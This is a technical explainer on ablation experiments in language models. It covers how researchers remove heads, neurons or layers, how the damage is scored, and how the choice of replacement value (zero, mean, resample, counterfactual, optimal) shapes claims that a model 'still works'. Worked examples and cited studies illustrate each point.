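# What it should mean for a model to still work after an ablation

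## What an ablation is and what it is meant to show

An ablation is an experiment in which a researcher switches off one part of a trained neural network and measures how the network behaves without it. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the word from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Biologists ablate tissue to learn what it does for the organism. In a large language model, the part may be a single neuron or several consecutive layers. Researchers often report that the model "still works" after an ablation, usually on the grounds that its text is fluent or that a standard error score has barely changed.

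When developers publish a new model design, they often use "ablation study" in a second sense, to mean that they retrained the system without one ingredient, such as a source of data, and compared the two versions. The rest of the retrained system could adapt to the missing ingredient throughout training. In the experiments described here, the rest of the model can't adapt, because the researcher leaves all the other weights (the numbers a network learns in training) unchanged. Ablating a trained model shows what that particular model relies on, which can differ from what retraining shows to be worth including, because a model may rely heavily on a part that a retrained version would do perfectly well without.

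### The parts a researcher can remove

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Most large language models are transformers, a design that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in a way that makes ablation easy to picture. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer adds its output to the vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream, which is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A final step converts the total into a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities.

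Every layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). The heads work in parallel and move information between token positions. The MLP block handles each position separately and consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), one head copies "Nobel" to the position of the next word, "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize".

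Since the components only add to the stream, removing one is simple. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave every head a switch ξ that is either 1 or 0:

attention output = ξ₁·head₁ + ξ₂·head₂ + … + ξₙ·headₙ

A head contributes nothing when its switch is set to 0. Researchers remove neurons in much the same way. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, sets the activations of chosen neurons to zero at every token position except the first. A researcher can delete a whole layer by passing the stream around it unchanged, or remove a direction by subtracting the part of the stream that lies along it. In all these cases the later layers receive an altered stream, so the measured effect includes the changes that the removal causes in those layers.

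Heads, neurons and layers may not be the right units to ablate. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not naturally divide into these units, because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span more than one layer. Removing one head may therefore damage several functions at once. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of the method, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that an ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it matters for.

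### How researchers score the damage

Most researchers first check how well the ablated model predicts real text. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(actual token | tokens before it)

Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, the same as for an even guess between two tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

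*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on shrinking language models by deleting layers, reports how much deleting a single layer can affect a model. Llama2-7B, an open model with 32 layers, had a perplexity of 7.60 on 100 samples from a collection of books. Deleting its last layer raised perplexity to 13.37, an increase in loss of 0.56 nats. Most of this increase came from removing the layer's MLP. Deleting only the MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only the attention half raised it to 7.65.

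Loss compares the model with a text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the ablated model with the intact one. If p is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and q the ablated model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over every possible token y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the intact model gives "Rome" 90 percent and "Paris" 10 percent, and the ablated model gives each 50 percent. The divergence is 0.37 nats. If the text happens to continue with "Paris", the loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.69, so by that measure the damaged model has improved. The KL divergence registers a change whichever word comes next, and gains on some tokens cannot cancel harm on others.

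Tests of ability come in two forms. In likelihood scoring, the researcher supplies several answers and scores the model on which one it gives the highest probability. In generation scoring, the model has to produce the answer itself, and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so an early error can ruin everything after it. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* that the choice of method changes which layers appear to matter.

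Fluency measures are cruder. Broken models often loop, and a simple check for this is the repetition rate, the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. A passage of 23 words contains 20 such sequences, and if only 5 are distinct, the repetition rate is 75 percent. A low rate rules out looping but doesn't measure whether the text is true or answers the question.

### One formula, two fields

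The arithmetic behind nearly all of this work is older than the transformer. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit in a small network as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Later researchers kept the subtraction and varied the score:

importance of A = P(model without A) − P(intact model)

Here A is the component and P the chosen measure of performance. If P is an error such as the loss, a larger number means more damage; if P is accuracy, damage appears as a negative number. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) uses perplexity for P and shows that, in two models of 70 billion parameters or more, removing one of the first few layers can raise perplexity above 10,000. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measure loss against the intact model's predictions, so an ablation that corrects one of the model's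 mistakes counts as a change. This is appropriate if the aim is to explain the model rather than evaluate its performance.

Mozer and Smolensky wanted to use their number both to understand a network and to trim it. Those aims have since become separate fields. Pruning researchers look for parts to delete so that a model runs faster or fits on smaller hardware, while interpretability researchers try to explain how a model produces its behaviour. Both need to know what happens when a part is missing, and prefer to test this without retraining. They also share shortcuts. Calculating the number exactly takes a full run through the data for every component, so Mozer and Smolensky estimated it from the slope of the error as a unit's contribution begins to fade. Michel and colleagues used a very similar estimate for attention heads three decades later.

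Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the encoder of an English–French translation model and found that only 8 of 96 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality. Removing four of those 8 improved it. When they removed many heads together, they could take out about 20 percent of the translation model's heads and 40 percent of those in BERT, an early language model, before performance noticeably suffered. The results were useful for making models faster, and they also showed something about how transformers work. Interpretability researchers needed a new kind of evidence at the time. As Kadem and Zheng recount, many had been explaining predictions by looking at which words a head attends to, until experiments showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction. Switching a head off was a way to intervene on the model, and pruning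 researchers had already developed the tools for it. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the on/off switches from Michel and colleagues, now for MLP blocks as well as heads.

Interpretability researchers borrowed from pruning both the practice of switching off parts of a network and the way of scoring the result, but the scoring suits interpretability less well. The goal in pruning is to remove parts without changing performance, and a small average loss is acceptable. Mozer and Smolensky wrote that one might prefer a simple network that is right in 95 percent of cases to a complex one that is always right. One of their own examples shows what this preference can leave out. They trained a network with four on/off inputs, A to D, to switch its output on when A and B are both on (the rule) or when all four inputs are off (the exception). The network learned one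 hidden unit for each. The rule unit had a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17, so pruning would delete the exception unit and leave a network that handles 15 of the 16 possible inputs. That is a good result for compression, but an account of the network based on it would omit one of the two things the network had learned.

The ranking also depended on the error measure. With squared error, then the usual choice, the exception unit came out slightly more relevant than the rule unit (0.033 against 0.029).

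Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. By that standard, an exception matters even if it barely changes the average score. If the score doesn't change after an ablation, the component may do nothing, it may do something the test didn't require, or later parts of the model may have made up for its absence. Someone explaining the model needs to know which of these is true, though someone pruning it often doesn't.

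### Four claims and what each requires

Researchers use ablations to support four different claims, which need different measurements.

| Claim | What the researcher removes | What the researcher must measure |
|---|---|---|
| The component is dispensable | The component | Every behaviour the claim covers, each against a stated tolerance |
| The component is needed for task X | The component | A clear fall in performance on X |
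| The component serves X and not other tasks | The component | A fall on X, and no comparable fall on a broad set of other tasks |
| The component alone is enough for X | Everything except the component | Performance on X close to the intact model's |

The first two claims call for the same edit but require very different amounts of evidence. One clear failure on X can support an importance claim, the claim that a component is needed for a named behaviour. Calling a component dispensable without qualification is a claim about everything the model can do, which no set of tests covers. The defensible version is a survival claim, which is that after a stated ablation the model keeps certain named behaviours within a stated margin. Michel and colleagues were careful to call a head whose removal changes little "redundant given the rest of the model", which leaves open what happens once the rest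 has changed too. When they removed heads jointly from BERT, performance dropped sharply after more than 40 percent were removed. Kadem and Zheng nonetheless credit them in a review with showing that 70 to 90 percent of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss of performance, a figure that Michel and colleagues' joint-removal experiment does not support.

The third claim needs evidence that the ablation harms performance on one kind of task but not on others. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues, who removed heads associated with countries and found that answers to geography questions got worse while accuracy in other categories held up. If the researchers had tested only geography, they could not have told whether the heads were specialised or were needed for questions of any kind. A comparison with randomly chosen heads also guards against mistaking general damage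 for a specific loss.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that neither the second claim nor the fourth implies the other. In the first circuit, a component C produces the right output only if both A and B supply the right signal. Removing either breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary, but neither is sufficient by itself. In the second, C needs the right signal from only one of them. Each is sufficient, and removing only one changes nothing. Anyone who tested them one at a time would conclude that both are dispensable, but removing both would destroy the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real transformers contain such arrangements, for instance backup heads that take over when another head fails.

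Researchers test for sufficiency in two main ways. They can run the model on an input where the behaviour is absent, copy in a component's output from an input where it is present, and see whether the behaviour returns. Or they can run a keep-only test, ablating everything outside a chosen set of components. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during AI training, recommends the copying test for sufficiency and the reverse copy for necessity. It uses a more modest label, "component-removal effect", for setting a component to zero. For a stronger case, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for several results together: restoring the components brings the behaviour back, removing them destroys it, a simpler substitute preserves it, and all of this holds on examples not used in the search.

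### Five choices behind the words "still works"

A survival claim has no definite content until the researcher has fixed five things:

1. what was removed;
2. what replaced it;
3. on which inputs the model ran;
4. which behaviours the researcher checked;
5. how much loss counts as tolerable.

If any of these is missing, a reader cannot tell what result would have counted against the claim. These choices also affect the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, divided the design of an ablation more finely, into six choices plus a metric, and found that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices. They then retested a well-known set of heads in GPT-2 that earlier work had linked to sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right continuation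 is "Mary". In the original keep-only test, this set recovered 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. With other reasonable methods, the same set scored above 100 percent or below zero.

Even "one redundant layer" is an ambiguous description of what was removed, because different tests can identify different layers. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared ways of finding such a layer in the model Qwen3-8B. A test based on the similarity of the layers' internal representations selected layer 7, and deleting it raised perplexity by 9.6 percent. A test that swapped two layers and checked the effect on the output selected layer 17, and deleting that layer raised perplexity by 2.5 percent. The description should also state what replaced the removed component, because setting a component to zero and setting it to its average value can damage the model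 by different amounts.

An ablation tests the model only on the text it is given, so the result can depend on which text is used. Several pruning methods delete whichever layer raises perplexity least, and *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the layers selected this way change with the text used for scoring. Michel and colleagues found some stability when they repeated their head removals on a different kind of text. The effects correlated at above 0.5, and the most important heads tended to be the same. This is more reassuring about the most important heads than about the many whose removal seemed harmless.

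Tolerance is easy to set wrongly, though it looks like the simplest of the five. Men and colleagues report each pruned model's average score as a percentage of the original's. One rival method they tested, LLM-Pruner, cut Llama2-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 45.39 to 23.33. That is 51 percent of the original score, but MMLU questions have four options, so blind guessing scores about 25, and the pruned model did no better than that. A tolerance stated as a share of the original score should therefore be measured from the guessing score, not from zero.

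The same experiments show how two researchers can reach opposite verdicts on one edit. Men and colleagues used their method to delete layers that held 27.1 percent of Llama2-7B's parameters. The model's MMLU score fell from 45.39 to 43.96, so a researcher who checks MMLU and accepts a loss of two points would conclude that the model still works. Its score on XSum, where the model writes a short summary of a news article, fell from 19.40 to 0.67, so a researcher who checks XSum and accepts losing up to half the score would conclude that the model is broken. Men and colleagues averaged over 13 benchmarks, found that the model kept 86.31 percent of its performance, and concluded that their method maintains most of a model's capabilities.

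Perplexity would not have settled the dispute. In a compressed version of the same model, deleting 5 of the 32 layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 11.42, an increase of 42 percent, but left the MMLU score unchanged at 43.17. A researcher judging the deletion by perplexity would have rejected it.

Neither imaginary researcher measured incorrectly. They tested different survival claims, and they disagree only because both report the result as whether the model "still works". It is true that "Llama2-7B without these layers keeps its MMLU score to within two points", and false that "Llama2-7B without these layers keeps at least half its XSum score".

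## Choosing what replaces the removed part

A researcher who ablates a component has to decide what the later layers receive in place of its output. A vector of zeros is still a value that enters the later layers' arithmetic, and the component may never produce it in normal use. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a study of how few components a single prediction depends on, Oskin (2026) points out that nothing in the transformer architecture favours one replacement over another. Yet the choice can determine whether the model appears to work after the ablation.

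### Five replacements

A(x) is the component's normal output on an input x, and M(x; a) is the model's prediction on x when the researcher overwrites that output with the value a. The common methods differ only in their choice of a.

| Method | Ablated model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M(x; 0) | Nothing the component wrote | Its response to this input and any constant it always adds |
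| Mean ablation | M(x; average of A(X′)) | Whatever the component writes on all the averaged inputs | Differences between those inputs |
| Resample ablation | M(x; A(X′)), with X′ drawn at random | Realistic values | The link between the value and the current input |
| Counterfactual ablation | M(x; A(π(x))) | Everything that x and its matched input share | The detail in which they differ |
| Optimal ablation | M(x; a\*) | A constant chosen to do the least harm | Differences between inputs |

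In the counterfactual row, π(x) stands for the matched input. A much-studied task called indirect object identification (IOI) uses sentences like the one about John buying flowers for Mary, and there the matched input has the same wording with different names. In the last row, a\* is the constant that minimises the average divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's:

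a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

Here E is the average over the task's inputs X, and L is the KL divergence. Li and Janson, who introduced the method, search for a\* by gradient descent, starting from the mean and keeping the model's weights frozen.

Zero, mean and optimal ablation correspond to edits that an engineer could make permanent. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, used such edits to cut small single-task models out of GPT-2. Zeroing a component is equivalent to deleting it, and mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a bias term, a fixed vector that the model adds every time. In GPT-2 small, deleting one attention head removes 196,608 weights, and a bias term adds back 768 numbers. Resample and counterfactual ablation need a second text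 to take values from, so they are useful for experiments but not for shrinking a model. Pruning methods that zero only the weakly active neurons at each token differ from both groups because what they remove depends on the input.

Researchers using these methods also have smaller decisions to make. When Li and Janson ablated single components, they computed a separate mean for each token position except the first, which they left unchanged because it holds the same padding token in every text. Attention heads often read from that position when nothing in the text stands out, so overwriting it can damage the model without removing any information about the text.

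### Lost information and false information

Overwriting a component can harm a prediction in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the model loses the information the component carried about the input. In spoofing, the replacement inserts wrong information. The new value may belong to another input, so the model answers as if given that input. Or it may conflict with what the other components carry, which gives the later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

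Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed and the rest of the model handles its absence sensibly, the model gives each label a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead substitutes the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

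A made-up attention head shows how this affects the common methods. The head writes 5 plus a signal, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest. The next part of the model subtracts 5, doubles the result and uses it as the logit for "yes". The right answer is "yes" when the signal is +1 and "no" when it is −1. If the logit is z, the loss is log(1 + e^−z) when "yes" is right and log(1 + e^z) when "no" is right.

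| | Head's output | Logit | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 or 4 | +2 or −2, always the right sign | 0.13 | 100% |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Resample ablation | 6 or 4 at random | +2 or −2 at random | 1.13 | 50% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −10 | 5.00 | 50% |

All three ablations remove the same information, the sign of the signal, and reduce the model to chance accuracy. The losses differ because the model's confidence differs. Under mean ablation, the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability. Under resample ablation, it is fairly confident and right half the time, so its loss is the average of 0.13 when it is right and 2.13 when it is wrong. Under zero ablation, the next part still subtracts 5, so the model answers "no" to everything with near certainty. The loss is then almost zero when "no" is right and 10 nats when it isn't.

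Measured by the rise in loss, the head's importance would be 0.57 under mean ablation and 4.87 under zero ablation. About 88 percent of the zero-ablation figure is spoofing. Counterfactual ablation with the signal reversed would give a loss of 2.13 and an accuracy of zero. This is worse than chance because the replacement still depends on the input, and flipping the ablated model's answers would make them all correct.

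Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a single scale. They take two matched inputs with opposite answers and compare the component's outputs on them. If m is the midpoint of the two outputs, and Δ is the output on the partner input minus the output on the current one, then writing in the value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the partner's signal. In the made-up example, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on every input. Zero ablation gives −5 on the "yes" inputs and +5 on the "no" inputs, so on half the inputs it strengthens the signal it was meant to remove.

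Ahmad and colleagues applied the scale to neurons that four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters use to classify statements as true or false. The mean over a balanced set of statements was near 0 on this scale overall, but not for every pair. The formula divides by Δ, so when the component's two outputs are close together, even a small distance between the mean and their midpoint gives a large dose. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which input supplies the value. Their results cover one task and one answer token, but the formula applies to any component whose output is a single number that differs between two matched inputs.

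### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson argue that a measure of importance should include as little spoofing as possible. If two replacements both carry no information about the input and one does more damage, the extra damage can't come from losing the component's information, because both replacements remove all of it. They therefore replace the component with the constant that does the least damage, and a short proof shows that no other input-independent replacement does less.

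Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always outputs the constant a:

g(a) = E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

Now take any replacement R that does not depend on the input. It may be a fixed value, as in zero and mean ablation, or a random one, as in resample ablation. Suppose R happens to equal a. Because R is independent of the input, knowing its value says nothing about which inputs the model is reading, so the average loss is still g(a). Averaging over all the values R can take gives E[g(R)]. An average can't be smaller than the smallest value that goes into it, and a\* is by definition where g is smallest, so

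g(a\*) ≤ E[ g(R) ]

The proof fails for counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the input and can give away part of the answer.

By the inequality, if removing a component does little damage under zero, mean or resample ablation, the optimal gap is no larger on the same inputs and with the same loss. Losing the component's information therefore does little harm, so even a harsh replacement can support a claim that the model still works. Large damage under one of those methods doesn't show that the component is important, because spoofing may be the cause. Supporting that claim requires a gentler replacement.

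In 2024, Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement matters in GPT-2 small by ablating each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn on the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

| Method | Average gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
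| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, about two thirds of the damage under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation could have been avoided without restoring any information. The last column matters more for finding which components a task relies on. Zero ablation's ranking of components agreed least with the counterfactual ranking, so it does more than inflate every score by the same factor. This disagreement counts against zero ablation only if the counterfactual ranking is a good reference. Li and Janson think counterfactual ablation was the best method available before theirs, because matched inputs share most of their words and so introduce few contradictions.

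The optimal constant can also understate how much the removed part matters. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may activate mechanisms that the intact model does not rely on for the task, though they doubt that a model would keep many spare mechanisms for anything complex. It also doesn't always remove spoofing, because a component that carries strong and exact information may have no value that means "unknown". Using it takes more work too, because the best constant for a component depends on what else the researcher has removed, so a search through many combinations needs new constants for each one.

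A more practical limit of counterfactual ablation is that many inputs have no good partner. Li and Janson give the example of adding "not" to a sentence about Paris. The extra word shifts every later word by one position, so the replacement values for most of the sentence come from the wrong words. Resample ablation has the same weakness wherever the texts differ in structure. It did relatively little damage on a task whose prompts all followed one template, and much more on IOI, which mixes several templates.

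### The case for zero

Zero ablation has remained common despite these results, and for some questions it is the right test. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become active when a model is trained to reason at length about mathematics. They describe a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Mean ablation removes δ but keeps μ, while zero ablation removes both. Park and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely, and only zero ablation does that.

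They also had trouble finding a suitable mean. A mean works well when all the prompts follow a template, but competition problems differ in length and content, and a head may do different things at different stages of a long solution. In a pilot on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, they mean-ablated two groups of five heads, one linked to reasoning training and one to the model before that training. Ablating either group lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50, so the test did not distinguish the groups. The main experiment used zero ablation on groups of roughly five to ten heads. The score on the same problems fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the older ones. It fell to zero without a third group, which Park and colleagues had linked to trivia questions.

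A method can separate groups more clearly without measuring them more accurately. Zero ablation can separate two groups because one carries more information, or because its heads have larger average outputs, whose absence disrupts later layers. Either could explain a score of zero on competition mathematics after the removal of a few trivia heads. Park and colleagues therefore treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

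In some parts of a model, the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, studied the individual numbers that attention heads compute before writing to the residual stream. Most were centred on zero, so their means were close to zero. When they ablated a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B, its next-token accuracy fell from 60.1 percent to 48.0 percent with zeros, 49.7 percent with means, and 51.3 percent with each number's most common value, a method they call peak ablation. Using values taken from random or machine-generated text lowered accuracy to between 18 and 27 percent.

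Zeroing weights is also similar to replacing them with their average, since weights tend to centre on zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages small models and compares their errors with those of people with language disorders. In its test on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, replacing damaged weights with the average of the whole matrix instead of zero changed the typical KL divergence by only about 2 percent. Using row or column averages made the generated text more variable.

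Zero ablation is not always the harsher test, either. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared zeroing a component's output with replacing it with the same component's output on another prompt. They paired each prompt with one on which the model was about equally confident and its components contributed on a similar scale. They scored each intervention by the average squared change in the model's preference for the right answer, divided by twice the normal variance of that preference.

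On factual questions in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block's score was 2.31 times as high under swapping, which replaces the block's output with its output from another prompt, as under zero ablation. Swapping ranked the block first of 24 attention and MLP blocks, while zero ablation ranked it 9th. In one case, the model was given a prompt asking who owns Yahoo! Tech, with the block's output swapped in from a prompt about where the Cologne Carnival takes place. The right answer dropped from first place to 95th in the model's ranking.

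Guo and colleagues conclude that a component can matter because it carries particular content or because later computation depends on it being there at all. Where the content matters most, a wrong value does more harm than no value. Their choice of partner prompts also helped identify the content. The swap score was 0.081 when the partner prompt asked about the same relation, such as citizenship, but a different subject, and 0.172 when it asked about the same subject but a different relation. The first MLP block therefore seems to carry mainly the kind of question being asked, which a single zero-ablation score could not have shown.

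### Removal tests and keep-only tests

The choice of replacement has the largest effect when a researcher replaces almost everything. Oskin trained a 12-layer model based on the design of GPT-2 small and identified the neurons and attention channels that contributed most to individual predictions. In the removal test, he replaced these components and checked whether the prediction changed. In the keep-only test, he replaced everything else and checked whether the prediction stayed the same.

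| Replacement | Removal test: prediction changed | Keep-only test: prediction survived |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

The choice of replacement changed the removal result by at most seven percentage points, but it changed the keep-only result from 33 percent to 3 percent, the lower figure coming from resample ablation. Someone who read only the removal results of such a study would think the choice unimportant. Citing only the 33 percent would make the identified components seem eleven times as self-sufficient as resample ablation suggests.

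Oskin traces the difference to components that lower the predicted token's logit. In this model, the negative contributions added up to about twenty times the net result. Zeroing everything outside the chosen set removes those negative contributions too. Suppose the chosen components add 3 to the answer's logit and everything else takes away 2. The intact logit is 1, but zeroing the rest raises it to 3 if the chosen components' outputs don't change. The model may therefore still give the answer because the components that lowered its logit were removed. Under mean or resample ablation, the other components still produce some output, which the chosen set has to outweigh.

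A removal test involves far fewer replacements. When it removes a component with a large positive contribution, the prediction loses that contribution whatever value replaces it, so the three methods mostly agree.

Some predictions also survive a keep-only test with nothing kept. When Oskin zeroed every component at the position where the model makes its prediction, leaving only the embedding of the current token, the model still gave its original answer in 12 percent of cases. He excluded these cases when he later searched for the smallest set of components that could reproduce a prediction with the rest zeroed. The median set had 8 of the model's 46,080 components, and 8 randomly chosen components never reproduced the prediction in 115 attempts.

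Oskin then checked whether such small sets depended on replacing components with zeros. He ran a simpler search both with zeros and with an estimate of the routine output the removed components would normally pass from layer to layer. The median set had 16 components with zeros and 18 with the estimate. This is good evidence that small sufficient sets exist in that model with either replacement. It does not support the 33 percent figure, which came from components chosen for their contributions rather than by a search for a set that works.

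Li and Janson found a similar sensitivity when they searched for small sets of connections that could perform the IOI task. With 1,000 connections kept, the best set under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32 percent lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resample ablation. At the same size or smaller, the sets found by automatic search beat the one earlier researchers had worked out by hand by about 85 percent under the older methods, but by only 29 percent under optimal ablation. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because the hand-made set was based on a detailed understanding of the task and should have contained most of the connections that matter.

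### What a mean can hide

Mean ablation is an attractive default because it avoids the worst of zero ablation's spoofing. But several of its weaknesses make a component look less necessary than it is, which matters most for claims that a model still works.

Mean ablation can't detect a component that only supplies a constant. If another head in the made-up example carried the signal and this one always wrote 5, mean ablation would replace 5 with 5, the loss would stay at 0.13, and the head would appear to do nothing. Zero ablation would move the logit to −8 or −12, raise the loss to 4.00 and reduce accuracy to 50 percent. The head carries no information about the input, but deleting it breaks the model. Someone who wants to delete the head needs the zero result, unless they are willing to replace it with a bias term.

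The result of mean ablation also depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose a component writes 4 when the next word should be a name and 0 otherwise. Its mean over IOI prompts, which all require a name, is 4, so mean ablation on those prompts changes nothing. Its mean over ordinary text is close to 0, so replacing its output with that mean removes the model's cue that a name should come next. Averaging over task prompts therefore preserves information about what the task is. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between John and Mary, taking the need for a name as given. It is misleading as evidence that the model can do the task without the component, because the replacement supplies part of the answer.

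Averages can even contain information about individual prompts. IOI prompts vary in length, so only a few reach the last token positions, and the average at the final position may come from a single prompt. Ablating the component on that prompt then leaves its value unchanged. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Finally, the mean may not be a typical value. Pochinkov and colleagues found a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose outputs clustered around two values, neither of them zero. The mean of such a neuron's outputs can fall between the clusters, at a value the neuron rarely produces. The head in the made-up example never writes exactly 5, but using the mean did no harm there because the next part only subtracts and doubles. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the later computation is linear in this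 way and the error is squared. Most later computation in a transformer is not linear, and in those cases the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

### Matching the replacement to the claim

The right replacement depends on what the researcher wants to say about the model afterwards.

| Claim | Suitable replacement | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The component can be deleted | Zero | A failure may come from a missing constant |
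| A fixed vector can stand in for the component | Mean or optimal, with the same constant used in the final model | The constant must work on inputs that did not help to choose it |
| The task needs information the component carries | Optimal | The constant may bring unused mechanisms into play |
| The component carries a particular detail, such as a name | Counterfactual | The two inputs must line up word for word |
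| A set of components is enough for the task | Resample or counterfactual, with zero for comparison | Some predictions survive with nothing kept |

To show that a model still works after an ablation, a researcher should test it with the same replacement that the final model will contain. If an engineer plans to delete a layer, mean ablation tests a different model from the one that will be used. If the aim is instead to learn whether the layer's information matters, failure under zero ablation is weak evidence that it does, and a researcher should repeat the test with a less disruptive replacement before calling the layer important.

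A claim about a specific edit needs only one replacement, but a general claim about what a component does, or any keep-only result, needs at least two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, repeated its main tests using means instead of zeros. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which presents a method for finding heads that take over when others fail, compared four replacements on GPT-2 small. The standard approach of ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. A new method could therefore appear better or worse than the standard one only because the two studies used different replacements.

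Comparisons should also keep the details of the replacement the same. Researchers who use means should state which texts and token positions they averaged over. Those who resample should use the same random draw for both conditions, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does, so that differences between draws aren't mistaken for a difference between the conditions.

When different replacements give different results, the difference often helps show what the component does. If zero ablation breaks the model and mean ablation doesn't, the later layers probably depend on a constant that the component supplies. If a swapped value does more harm than zero, the component probably carries specific content. If a mean over task prompts is harmless but a mean over ordinary text does harm, the component may mark the input as an instance of the task.

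## What a small rise in loss can hide

Researchers have good reasons to check loss first after an ablation. Most of a language model's training aims to lower its loss, so a rise means that the model has become worse at the task it was trained for. Loss is measured on every token of the text, whereas an exam covers only the topics of its questions. Loss also doesn't depend on an answer format, while a model that knows the answer can fail a test because it writes "the second option" where the marking program expects "B".

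Loss takes little compute to measure, and the measurement has little noise. If a model scores 50 percent on an exam of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a true fall of one point is hard to detect. A million tokens of text give a million measurements of loss. If the effect of an ablation varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.001 nats. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true standard error is larger, but researchers can still detect rises in loss far too small to show up in an exam score.

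That precision applies only to the average. A model can lose an important ability while its average loss barely rises, as two simple calculations show.

### Damage to a few tokens

Suppose an intact model has a loss of 2.00 nats per token and an ablation raises it by 2.9 percent. The rise is 0.058 nats per token, and perplexity goes from 7.39 to 7.83. If the loss rises equally on every token, a right answer that had a probability of 90 percent now has 85 percent, which few users would notice.

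The same average could also come from much worse damage to a small share of the tokens. If all the damage falls evenly on a share s of them, the loss on each rises by 0.058/s nats, and a probability p on the correct token falls to p·e^(−0.058/s).

| Share of tokens damaged | Rise in loss on each | A right answer held at 90% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.058 nats | 85% |
| 10% | 0.58 nats | 50% |
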